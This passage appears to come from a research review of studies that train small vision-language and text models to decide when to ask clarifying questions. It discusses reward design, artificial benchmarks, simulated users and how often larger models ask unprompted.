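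Like Clarify-or-Answer, the system separates deciding whether to ask from writing the question or answer. A frozen language model writes one question and one answer, and a small trained component picks between them. Khebour and Krishnaswamy report that the system chose the best number of questions more consistently than two other reinforcement learning methods. However, the 7B model worked from a written list of candidates instead of a photo, and for a clear request the list contained only the right item. It could detect ambiguity by checking whether the list had more than one entry, which is much easier than finding every jacket in a picture.

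A reward for asking also has to distinguish useful questions from useless ones. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) tested the two parts of its reward separately on a text-only 7B model. Rewarding the model for asking when the request was ambiguous made it catch more ambiguous requests, but its questions were less productive. Rewarding only the information gained from the reply produced useful questions but too few of them, so the training needed both parts.

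*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closest to training a model to ask only when a mistake could do harm. It trains a multimodal model to interrupt its reasoning and ask about the fact that makes a request risky, with a limit of three questions. In one example, the user has two products, and the model asks whether they intend to use both or just one. A model trained this way could skip the question about the bus and still ask which medicine the parent means.

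### Small models, artificial questions and simulated users

The models in the three VLM studies had between 2 and 13 billion parameters, while frontier models are probably far larger. The ambiguity was also mostly artificial. GPT-4 made ClearVQA's questions ambiguous, GPT-5 wrote AQuA's, and Cao and colleagues selected and edited ContextClarify's items so that each lacked exactly one fact. A real user may leave out the child's weight, which bottle they mean and the time of the last dose all at once, and a system that asks only one question can't recover all three unless that question covers them all.

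No human users took part in these tests. Language models played the user in the ClearVQA and Clarify-or-Answer tests. Riedler and colleagues stopped after the model's first reply, so their results don't show whether the user would have ended up with a better answer. Nobody in these tests could ignore a question, misunderstand it or give up, which are the main ways a question wastes a real person's time.

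### Larger models

Among small models, larger ones seem to be better at deciding when to ask. On ClearVQA, the trained 13B model asked about 54% of ambiguous questions and the 7B model about 43%, with similar over-asking rates. In Clarify-or-Answer, training improved the 7B controller, but the 3B controller was still guessing. These comparisons are too few to predict how frontier-scale models would behave.

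Larger models don't ask for clarification much by default. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that Claude models asked more often than any others tested, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous text questions. They asked even less when the prompt included background passages. With an instruction, GPT-4o asked for clarification on about 44% of ClearVQA's ambiguous questions, but people rated its questions as much less specific than the trained 13B model's. It often asked the user for any relevant context instead of naming what was unclear.

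No published study appears to have applied any of these three methods to a frontier VLM. Outside researchers can't steer a closed model, because steering requires access to its activations, and they usually can't train one with reinforcement learning. They could put a separate controller in front of it, since a controller needs only the image and the question. Whether that would improve on the model's own judgement depends on how often the controller mistakes a clear question for an ambiguous one.
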